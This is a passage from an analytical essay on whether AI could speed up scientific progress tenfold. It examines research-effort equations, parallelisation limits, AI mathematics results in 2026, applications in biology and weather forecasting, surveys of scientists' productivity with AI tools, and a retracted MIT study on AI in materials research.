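The telephone, by contrast, seems to have been invented soon after it became possible. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent on the same day in 1876 as a rival, Elisha Gray. If an idea could be found at any time over several centuries, two people would rarely find it on the same day.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that several people had made independently, including calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that this was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look solitary only because rivals abandon their work when someone else publishes. Lemley makes a similar case for inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, noting that Edison improved the filament of a light bulb that others had already developed. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the technology writer Brian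 Potter looked for rival inventors of about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He calls multiple invention common in an extract published by (Roughly) Daily (2025).

Lists of famous cases cannot show how often ordinary discoveries are made independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to count all the ideas in a field. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implied that another team would make the discovery first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, 2.9% of structures were solved independently by multiple teams. Only about 0.02% of American patents were involved in formal disputes over who invented something first.

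If another team has a 2 to 3% chance each year of making a given discovery, the average wait is 33 to 50 years, and the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67%. For important ideas, Clancy suggests that the yearly chance might be 10%, which shortens the average wait to ten years and lowers the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within twenty years to 12%. He concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of almost any one scientist, but many of its smaller branches would not.

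The Cold War separated American and Soviet scientists long enough to test this. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians could have done the same work, but too few of them were studying those problems.

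The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because how long an idea waits depends on how many people can see its value beforehand. CRISPR attracted little attention for most of two decades, and then several groups raced to turn it into a tool. AI could remove most of the delay caused by neglect by following up every odd result that people ignore. It would help less in a race, because several good teams are already at work and experiments take up a larger share of the remaining time.

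Even the ten-year wait for important ideas is longer than the four years of thinking in the example of twenty discoveries. If these waits are typical, lack of attention has probably delayed science more than unavoidable experiments have. But if AI removed the waits, the experiments would take up nearly all the remaining time.

### New combinations of existing ideas

A theory of invention from the 1990s supports Amodei's view that researchers could pursue many major discoveries at once. The economist Martin Weitzman described new ideas as combinations of existing ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. The number of possible combinations soon grows so large that progress is limited by people's capacity to develop them. Because the ideas in each pair already exist, AI could explore many pairs at once.

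The economist Brian Arthur also saw technologies as combinations of earlier technologies, but he stressed that each one becomes a component of later ones. A jet engine needs a compressor and a turbine, and an airliner needs the engine. In a computer simulation, Arthur and a colleague found that complicated electronic circuits evolved from simple parts only when useful circuits of intermediate complexity came first. Recombination therefore increases the number of technologies at each stage without reducing the number of stages.

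More automation could lead firms to combine ideas that are closer together than before, even if it makes distant ideas relatively easier to combine. In the economic model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), this can happen because automation also changes how many firms do research and how quickly new inventions replace old ones.

### When extra researchers run out of parallel work

The equation behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast contains no chains. Doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, about 1.7 times, whether the world has ten million researchers or ten trillion. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they try an alternative that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that AI researchers do the work that is easiest to divide first. As their numbers grow, they find less and less to do except wait for experiments that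 must happen in sequence. The equation is

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. At today's level of effort, a 1% increase in S still raises the growth rate by 0.75%, just as in the main equation. The two equations therefore agree about small changes and differ enormously about large ones. Multiplying effort by 10^7, as in the conservative scenario, lifts the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or about thirteenfold. Under the main equation, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the same increase would lift it almost 180,000-fold.

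Each doubling of effort now adds the same amount to the growth rate, about 0.8 percentage points. This would be a big improvement today, from 1.5% to 2.3%, but a small one at the end of the decade, from 19.6% to 20.4%. Reaching ten times the ordinary pace takes about 160,000 times as much effort instead of 21.5 times.

Technology would grow at 19.6% a year only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, which amounts to 70 years of ordinary progress rather than a century. The equation also doesn't account for fishing out. The table shows how many years of progress each version gives in ten years. The bottom row includes fishing out at a strength that fits past growth.

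| Equation | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Main equation | 280 | 660 |
| Logarithmic, without fishing out | 70 | 130 |
| Logarithmic, with fishing out | 38 | 53 |

This is a serious problem for the forecast, whose best defence was its large margin for error. In the logarithmic version, extra effort adds so little that even the aggressive scenario yields only about half a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear, especially once fishing out is included. Nobody knows which equation is closer to the truth, because the historical record covers only modest increases in effort, for which the two give similar results.

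Trammell (2026) has since proposed a stricter limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues that there is a ceiling on how much research effort people and machines can use at once. No number of today's engineers, for example, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better "parallelization technology", such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates many AI agents, raises the ceiling.

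The pace of progress after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If the ceiling keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the standard forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, AI may raise the growth rate but will not make it keep rising.

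Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He thinks AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But copies of one model tend to share biases, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. To find out, they could give the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time and see when extra agents stop helping. The comparison of ten agents with one by Nie and colleagues is a small start.

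### Ways to shorten a chain

The minimum time can change, because researchers can sometimes find another route to a result. The human team that checked the Feit–Thompson theorem followed a textbook through one difficult result, while the AI agents avoided that result by proving a different one. The route that people took in the past may be much longer than the shortest one available.

Simulation can replace some experiments, or at least reduce the number of rounds needed. With an accurate enough model of a cell or a factory, researchers could try a thousand changes on a computer and test only the best few in reality. But building the model also takes experiments. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. More informative tests could reduce the number of rounds, even if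 each test took just as long.

Researchers can also start the next experiment before the last one has finished. If each experiment has three possible results, a laboratory could begin a follow-up for every one of them at once. Completing three rounds in the time of one would then take 13 experiments instead of 3. With ten rounds and two possible results each time, it would take 1,023 instead of 10, so the limit becomes equipment instead of time. The approach fails when an experiment needs something the previous one physically produces, such as a newly bred mouse.

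Good predictions would make sequential research much faster. Suppose AI could predict each result in the chain of twenty discoveries correctly nine times out of ten. A laboratory could start all twenty experiments at once based on those predictions, then restart the later ones after each wrong guess. It would finish in about three years on average, instead of twenty. But the most important results are often ones nobody predicted, so real chains would probably shrink much less.

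Faster instruments shorten experiments. Using organisms that divide more quickly, as McCarty suggests, would also shorten them, but only by a day or two each time. In AI research, many experiments are long computations in which each stage has to wait for the one before. Trammell points out that buying more chips lets a company run more of these computations at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can make each one finish sooner.

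Finally, AI could think faster than people. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This matters because some thinking is sequential, and a thousand people cannot finish a long argument in a thousandth of the time. If the four years of thinking before each experiment had to be done in sequence, extra copies working at human speed would not shorten the 100-year chain of twenty discoveries. Thinking ten times as fast would cut it to 28 years, and thinking a hundred times as fast would cut it to just under 21. In the fastest case, the experiments would take 20 years and the thinking less than ten months.

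## Which fields would speed up first

AI that replaces thinking would speed up some fields more than others, because thinking takes up nearly all of a mathematician's working time but only part of a biologist's. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains in high-energy particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

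### What lets a field move early

A field would probably benefit most from having a cheap and certain way to check results. AI systems can produce thousands of candidate answers, but somebody has to find the right ones. In mathematics and program search, as Fang, Zitnik and colleagues point out, a computer can check a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as an AI has generated it. If one candidate in a thousand is right, a mathematician can have a computer check them all overnight, while a biologist who pays $300 per test would spend $300,000 and might still miss the right one if the test is unreliable. Cheap checking also helps train models, because developers can reward correct answers without asking people to mark them.

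A field would also speed up sooner if it needs few physical experiments and already has plenty of data. AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures, which experimenters had worked out over half a century. Finally, a field would speed up sooner if few people have to approve a result before others can use it. Anyone can use a new theorem, but a new drug needs approval from ethics committees and regulators.

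The table ranks six groups of fields by these features.

| Field | Time to check a result | Physical experiments | Data | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Minutes to days | None | Plentiful | None |
| Software and AI | Minutes to weeks | None, but AI research needs many chips | Plentiful | Little |
| Simulation-heavy science | Hours to weeks | Some, to confirm the simulation | Good in places | Little |
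| Laboratory biology and materials | Days to months | Many | Good for DNA and protein structures, patchy elsewhere | Some safety and ethics rules |
| Medicine | Months to decades | Trials in people | Scattered and often private | A great deal |
| Experimental particle physics | Years to decades | Enormous machines | None beyond the reach of existing machines | Governments that pay for the machines |

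Individual problems can advance faster than the rest of their field. Predicting protein shapes is part of biology, but it had good data and a clean test. Every two years, the organisers of a contest asked entrants to predict structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

Mathematics did speed up first. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eleven days later, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced a proof that smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down, a question open for roughly 90 years. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, the hours one person would work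 full-time in 440 years, though nobody has measured how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's.

Human mathematicians had already done some of the groundwork. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, traces related results by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster to earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the company's own effort began.

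By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

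One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, but that it introduced a completely new and bizarre code.

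Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis dates from 1999 and held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered. According to its public listing, people understand only some parts.

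In November, Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. This includes the original 1859 hypothesis, which implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if they were placed at random. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

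| Problem | Year posed | Years open | AI result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | Proved in November |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1930s | About 90 | Solved in September |
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | 1946 | 80 | Disproved in May |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Almost 50 | Proved in November |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | 27 | Disproved in October |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 24 | Proved in October |

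These results also support the view that checking matters most. Aaronson wrote in November that people had so far withdrawn several AI results that came without a Lean proof but none that came with one. Without Lean, specialists would have needed years to decide whether to believe 17.4 million lines.

### What the results imply about the speed-up

The six problems in the table had been open for more than 430 years in total, and AI settled them within about six months. That total doesn't measure how far mathematics advanced, because most of the problems were open at the same time and a problem's age doesn't tell us how much longer people would have needed to solve it. As the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture approached, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Aaronson says his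 colleagues had also been closing in on another of the October results, which concerns quantum circuits.

Comparing rates gives a better estimate. Before 2026, mathematicians settled a little under 2% of the problems on Ben Green's list each year. At that rate, they would have settled about one problem in six months from a pool of 100 equally famous ones. If the six came from a pool of that size, the speed-up was six- or sevenfold. It would be over 20-fold with a pool of 30 and only about twofold with a pool of 300.

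The table leaves out many results. Aaronson picks out at least ten more from the October release that specialists had wanted for years. Adding ten to the count, with a pool of 100, raises the factor to about 17. A tenfold speed-up in settling well-known questions is therefore believable, at least for these six months. It may not last, because AI may have settled the easiest famous problems first, or it may grow as the models improve. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing researcher Yuen (2026) describes how AI settled a problem he had left open in 2016. GPT-5.5 had made little progress on it a month earlier.

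Settling famous questions is only part of mathematics, and it can have very little practical benefit. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in September 2026 that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. According to Aaronson, an earlier AI result had already given number theorists most of what they would gain from the Riemann hypothesis. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not help solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Even for 3-SAT, if the hidden constant in the running-time formula is one, OpenAI's algorithm would beat the best earlier methods only on problems with more variables than any computer could store.

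The October release also included a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use throughout signal processing. The new algorithm broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. But going by Aaronson's half-joking description of its running time, it would save about one step in three trillion when transforming a billion numbers.

Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the methods people invent while trying to solve them. Tao warned in the same post that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. People have built quickly on some other AI results from 2026. Two computer scientists published simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and people substantially improved on the unit-distance result within weeks, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. But the Riemann proof will be much harder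 to absorb. In November, Tao ranked three new proofs by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to understand it.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the rules of chess fix what counts as winning, while mathematicians keep choosing new questions and definitions. The 2026 results measure how fast AI can answer precise questions that people had already asked. Nobody has a comparable measure for new theories or good questions, so any speed-up factor for mathematics as a whole is still a guess.

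Software has most of the same advantages, but a program can pass all its tests and still have faults. In AI research, the slow steps are often large training runs, which need scarce chips.

### Weather forecasts and quantum gravity

Weather forecasting is AI's clearest success among the sciences that rely on simulation. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. Forecasters have decades of weather records to learn from, and they find out within days whether a storm forecast was right. They can also run a new model alongside the old ones before relying on it.

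A common rule of thumb is that weather forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade. If that holds for hurricanes, the extra day equals about ten years of ordinary progress. The first AI models to rival conventional forecasts appeared around 2022 and 2023, so the speed-up would be about threefold. This estimate is rough and covers one kind of forecast. Further gains may be harder because the atmosphere is chaotic.

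Theoretical physicists can write down a theory without a laboratory, but they have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for testing whether it describes the world. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper on an approach to quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. A Lean proof could confirm that the calculations follow from the assumptions, but physicists would still need evidence that the assumptions are true.

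### AlphaFold and robot-run laboratories

AlphaFold shows that a large speed-up in prediction can lead to a much smaller one in the research that uses it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold did 80 years of experimental work in one year. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. That made them about 1.4 times as productive in the activity closest to AlphaFold's own task. This figure may be too high, because the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold 2 first may already have been improving faster than others. But counting structures also leaves out research that became possible only because nobody had to determine the structure first.

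The same gap between designing and testing appears in more recent work. For *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), Anthropic gave a model one prompt and four follow-ups. Two other companies then tested 211 of its designs in the laboratory to see which attached to the toxins. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also set up its own biology laboratory, which suggests that the company expects to need experiments as well as models.

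Robots can shorten the testing. BigHat Biosciences, which combines AI with automated laboratories, tested about 1,010 variants of candidate drugs in roughly ten weeks while working with Claude. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that the best variant attached to its target more than ten times as strongly as the original.

Faster robots still need reliable checks. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded in 2024 that the lab had not made any new materials. The software that interpreted the X-ray patterns had probably mistaken known compounds for new ones in many cases. If nobody improves the analysis, a laboratory that makes samples ten times as fast produces more mistakes as well as more discoveries.

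### Drugs and particle accelerators

Wallstreetcn gives figures for the drug projects in Anthropic's October 2026 update. Most of these projects have not reached human testing. Divergence Labs used Claude to generate about 35,000 designs for an allergy drug in roughly a month, and early screening found three that removed a key antibody from immune cells better than the standard drug. Generate Biomedicines used Claude to redesign part of a cancer therapy, and immune cells in the laboratory then made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise tumours.

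Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that Anthropic bought, went from an idea for treating a rare muscular dystrophy to mouse experiments in under 18 months, and the early results were encouraging. Even if everything goes well, human trials could not start before the end of 2028.

The largest time savings were in paperwork. Enveda, another partner, cut the time its staff spent reviewing 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to less than three. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that usually takes people about three months. If a drug that took ten years to develop had been waiting on that document, saving the full three months would have shortened development by 2.5%. The companies chose these examples themselves, and nobody ran the same projects without AI for comparison. The examples are good evidence that AI can speed up parts of drug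 development, but weak evidence about how soon patients will benefit.

In particle physics, theory can be ready decades before the experiment. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not find it until 2012, in large part because they needed a powerful enough accelerator. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, so construction alone took longer than the decade in the forecast. More theorists would not have produced the collisions needed to find the Higgs, though AI could help engineers build faster or find more in the data physicists already have.

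### Whether the fast fields could supply a century alone

Whether the fast fields could make up the century even if medicine stood still, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, depends on how much weight those fields carry. Suppose fast fields account for a share *f* of all progress and every other field continues at its ordinary pace. For an average speed-up of ten, the fast fields have to speed up by

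(10 − (1 − f)) ÷ f

| Share of progress in the fast fields | Speed-up they need | Their progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19-fold | 190 years |
| 20% | 46-fold | 460 years |
| 5% | 181-fold | 1,810 years |

With thinking as the only input, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives about 280 years of progress in a decade in their conservative scenario and 660 in their aggressive one. If the fast fields advanced at those rates and other fields kept their usual pace, the fast fields would need to make up about a third of the weighted average in the conservative scenario, and 14% in the aggressive one, for overall progress to reach a century in that decade.

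American universities spend only about 5% of their research money on mathematics and computer science, and more than half on the life sciences. Spending probably understates the value of mathematics, because mathematics needs little equipment. Adding theoretical economics and simulation, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also count, would raise the share, but probably not to a third unless simulation replaced experiments in much of science and engineering. The argument is therefore most convincing to someone who already values theory highly.

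MacAskill and Moorhouse also list what people achieved between 1925 and 2025, which illustrates what an uneven century would leave out. If only the fields that need little experiment had advanced, people would have had Gödel's theorems, game theory and the theory of computation, but not penicillin, jet aircraft, high-yield crops or nuclear power. They would also have had no transistors, so most of computer science would have had no machines to run on. Enough theorems could still count as a century of "technological progress" under MacAskill and Moorhouse's broad definition, but most people would notice that these inventions were missing.

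Advances in fast fields can help slow ones. With better algorithms, simulations need less computation, and good simulations can replace some experiments. The October release included a method for multiplying large matrices in fewer steps, and most scientific simulations use matrix multiplication. But such methods often save time only for matrices far larger than anyone uses.

Scientists have sometimes taken decades to find a use for new mathematics. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used it for general relativity in 1915. AI might find such a use in days. Astronomers would still have had to wait for a solar eclipse, as they did until 1919, to check that gravity bends starlight.

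## What AI tools have done for working scientists, 2023 to 2026

The AI agents that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026 did much of the work without people. Few scientists use AI that way. Most direct the research themselves and use AI to read, write, program and analyse data. Several research groups have tried to measure how much this helps, and some of the largest studies come from companies that sell AI tools.

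### Seven hours a week

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models, listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. They used general models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations.

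The scientists reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week and put most of that time into more research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that the average includes only those who reported a net saving.

A scientist who works 45 hours a week and saves seven does what would otherwise take 52 hours, a speed-up factor of about 1.16. The factor for all scientists would be lower because some save no time. Checking the AI's output may reduce it further. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, losing a quarter of them would cut the factor to 1.12. But scientists also teach and sit on committees. If only 20 of the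 45 hours go to research and all the time saved is research time, research itself goes 1.35 times as fast.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, 16% more research effort raises the pace of progress by about 11%, so ten years would bring roughly eleven years of progress. The number of human researchers normally grows by 16% in a little under four years. To work ten times as fast, the same scientist would have to save 405 hours a week.

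Fifteen of the 18 authors hold posts at Google or Google DeepMind, and outsiders cannot check the Gemini records. Hall adds that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. These are reasons to suspect that the seven-hour figure is too high. However, Codreanu and colleagues also published findings less favorable to AI. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

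A growing backlog means that some of the time saved has not yet produced knowledge. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten good hypotheses a year and test them all. If AI raises the number to twelve, the laboratory still tests ten, and it gains only if it can tell which two to leave out. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine how good the waiting hypotheses were, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so the backlog may be worth less than its length suggests.

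Laboratory robots could help clear it, but James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that they can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

### Estimates from ChatGPT users

OpenAI published a similar study with a larger estimate two months later. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists in a programme that gives academics free access to OpenAI's best models. Software sorted about 580,000 of their messages by task. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), only 0.4% were requests for AI to do a whole piece of research on its own.

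The researchers also surveyed 251 participants, who estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take an average of 1.9 times as long without AI across eight kinds of research task. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that the estimate for coding was almost three times as long. For developing ideas, it was about twice as long. Around 45% said that having to check or correct the answers limited their usefulness.

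The factor of 1.9 is consistent with Google's seven hours saved per week if it applies only to work that scientists do with AI, and if that work takes about eight hours a week. Those eight hours would otherwise have taken fifteen. Applied to a whole 45-hour week, the factor would mean saving about 40 hours. The OpenAI group may also have gained more, because its members had applied for the tools and had access to newer models.

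One survey question asked participants to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and to say how much sooner it would come with AI. About half expected to gain three to six years, a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5 times. Another 21.6% chose seven to ten years, a speed-up of at least 3.3 times. A century of progress in a decade would require a tenfold speed-up, or a gain of nine years, so only people in the second group could have expected it. EconoTimes points out that these are expectations and do not show that AI has brought any discovery forward.

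Outside researchers also doubted the estimates. According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told reporters that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it than others. A small case study, *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), supports the first claim. In it, climate scientists wrote a research review with an AI assistant and then estimated how much AI had sped up the work. Their answers varied widely, with 54% saying two- to threefold and 31% saying more than tenfold. But they roughly agreed on how long a comparable task would take without AI, with estimates ranging from 100 to a little over 200 hours.

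Records of what people do with AI avoid the problem of faulty estimates. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), for example, analyses 207,000 research sessions to find out which scientific tasks people use its models for. Such records contain the request and the answer, but they don't normally show whether the answer was right, or whether anyone published or built on it.

### More papers on narrower topics

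Publication records show how often scientists use AI in finished work. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

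Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

The threefold difference is probably much larger than the effect of AI, because someone who writes many papers is more likely to use AI in at least one of them. Suppose half of all scientists write one paper and the other half write nine, and that AI appears in a small share of papers at random. Nine out of ten AI users would then have written nine papers, so users would average 8.2 papers and non-users about five, even though AI had made no difference. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, which makes it less likely that prolific scientists' greater chance of using AI explains the whole difference.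 They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Most of the AI in these papers is also much older than ChatGPT. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which scientists have used for decades to sort and simplify data. The results are therefore better evidence of the benefits of being good with data than of what artificial researchers could do.

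Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using software that places papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space. They drew batches of papers and calculated the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter in batches of AI papers than in batches of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, and concluded that AI tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

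This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that more research could mean less exploration. But the 4.63% difference between AI papers and other papers is small. AI papers make up around one in a hundred, so they can hardly have narrowed the range of science as a whole. The result would matter far more if AI did most research.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), is a better source on the effect of chatbots. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them, from January 2018 to June 2024. To find out which ones people had written with AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and looked for words that were more common in its versions. They then compared each author's output before and after the first paper with signs of AI, using similar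 authors without such signs as a control group.

After adopting AI, scientists posted 36% more papers on the archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on the one for biology and 60% more on the one for social science. The increase was largest, at up to 89%, for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and smallest for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests that AI helped mainly with writing in English. A biologist who drafts a paper in a week instead of a month can write up more results, but still has to do the experiments that produce them.

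The way researchers date AI adoption may exaggerate the increase. They can identify a new AI user only when that person posts a paper, so the recorded date tends to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that their method misses AI use in heavily edited text.

They also found that papers in more complex language were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The same reversal appeared in the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference. Editors and reviewers can therefore no longer use polished prose as a rough sign of careful work, just as they have more papers to read. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors and reviewers will rely more on an author's reputation or university.

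Some reviewers are using AI themselves to cope with the load. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this use.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI cited more books, and that the works they cited were slightly more recent and no more famous. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in 2023, people who reached papers through Bing also began to open a wider variety of them than people who came from Google. These findings are more encouraging than those of Hao and colleagues, and suggest that AI may widen what scientists read even if it narrows what they study.

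### The materials study that MIT disowned

None of these studies follows an AI tool from the laboratory to a finished product. A November 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to do so. It described a company with more than 1,000 researchers that had given some teams an AI tool for designing materials earlier than others. According to The Decoder, he wrote that teams with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

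Economists had been looking for evidence of this kind, and the paper spread quickly. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered it, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just shared the Nobel Prize, called it "fantastic". Toner-Rodgers submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal in the field.

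TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits* reports that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised concerns with Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, who took them to the university. In May the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the journal and the online archive to withdraw the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says that the author had left the university, but does not explain what the internal review found because of student privacy laws. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

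The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* went further and reported that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study. He has told other students that the trouble was about rights to the data.

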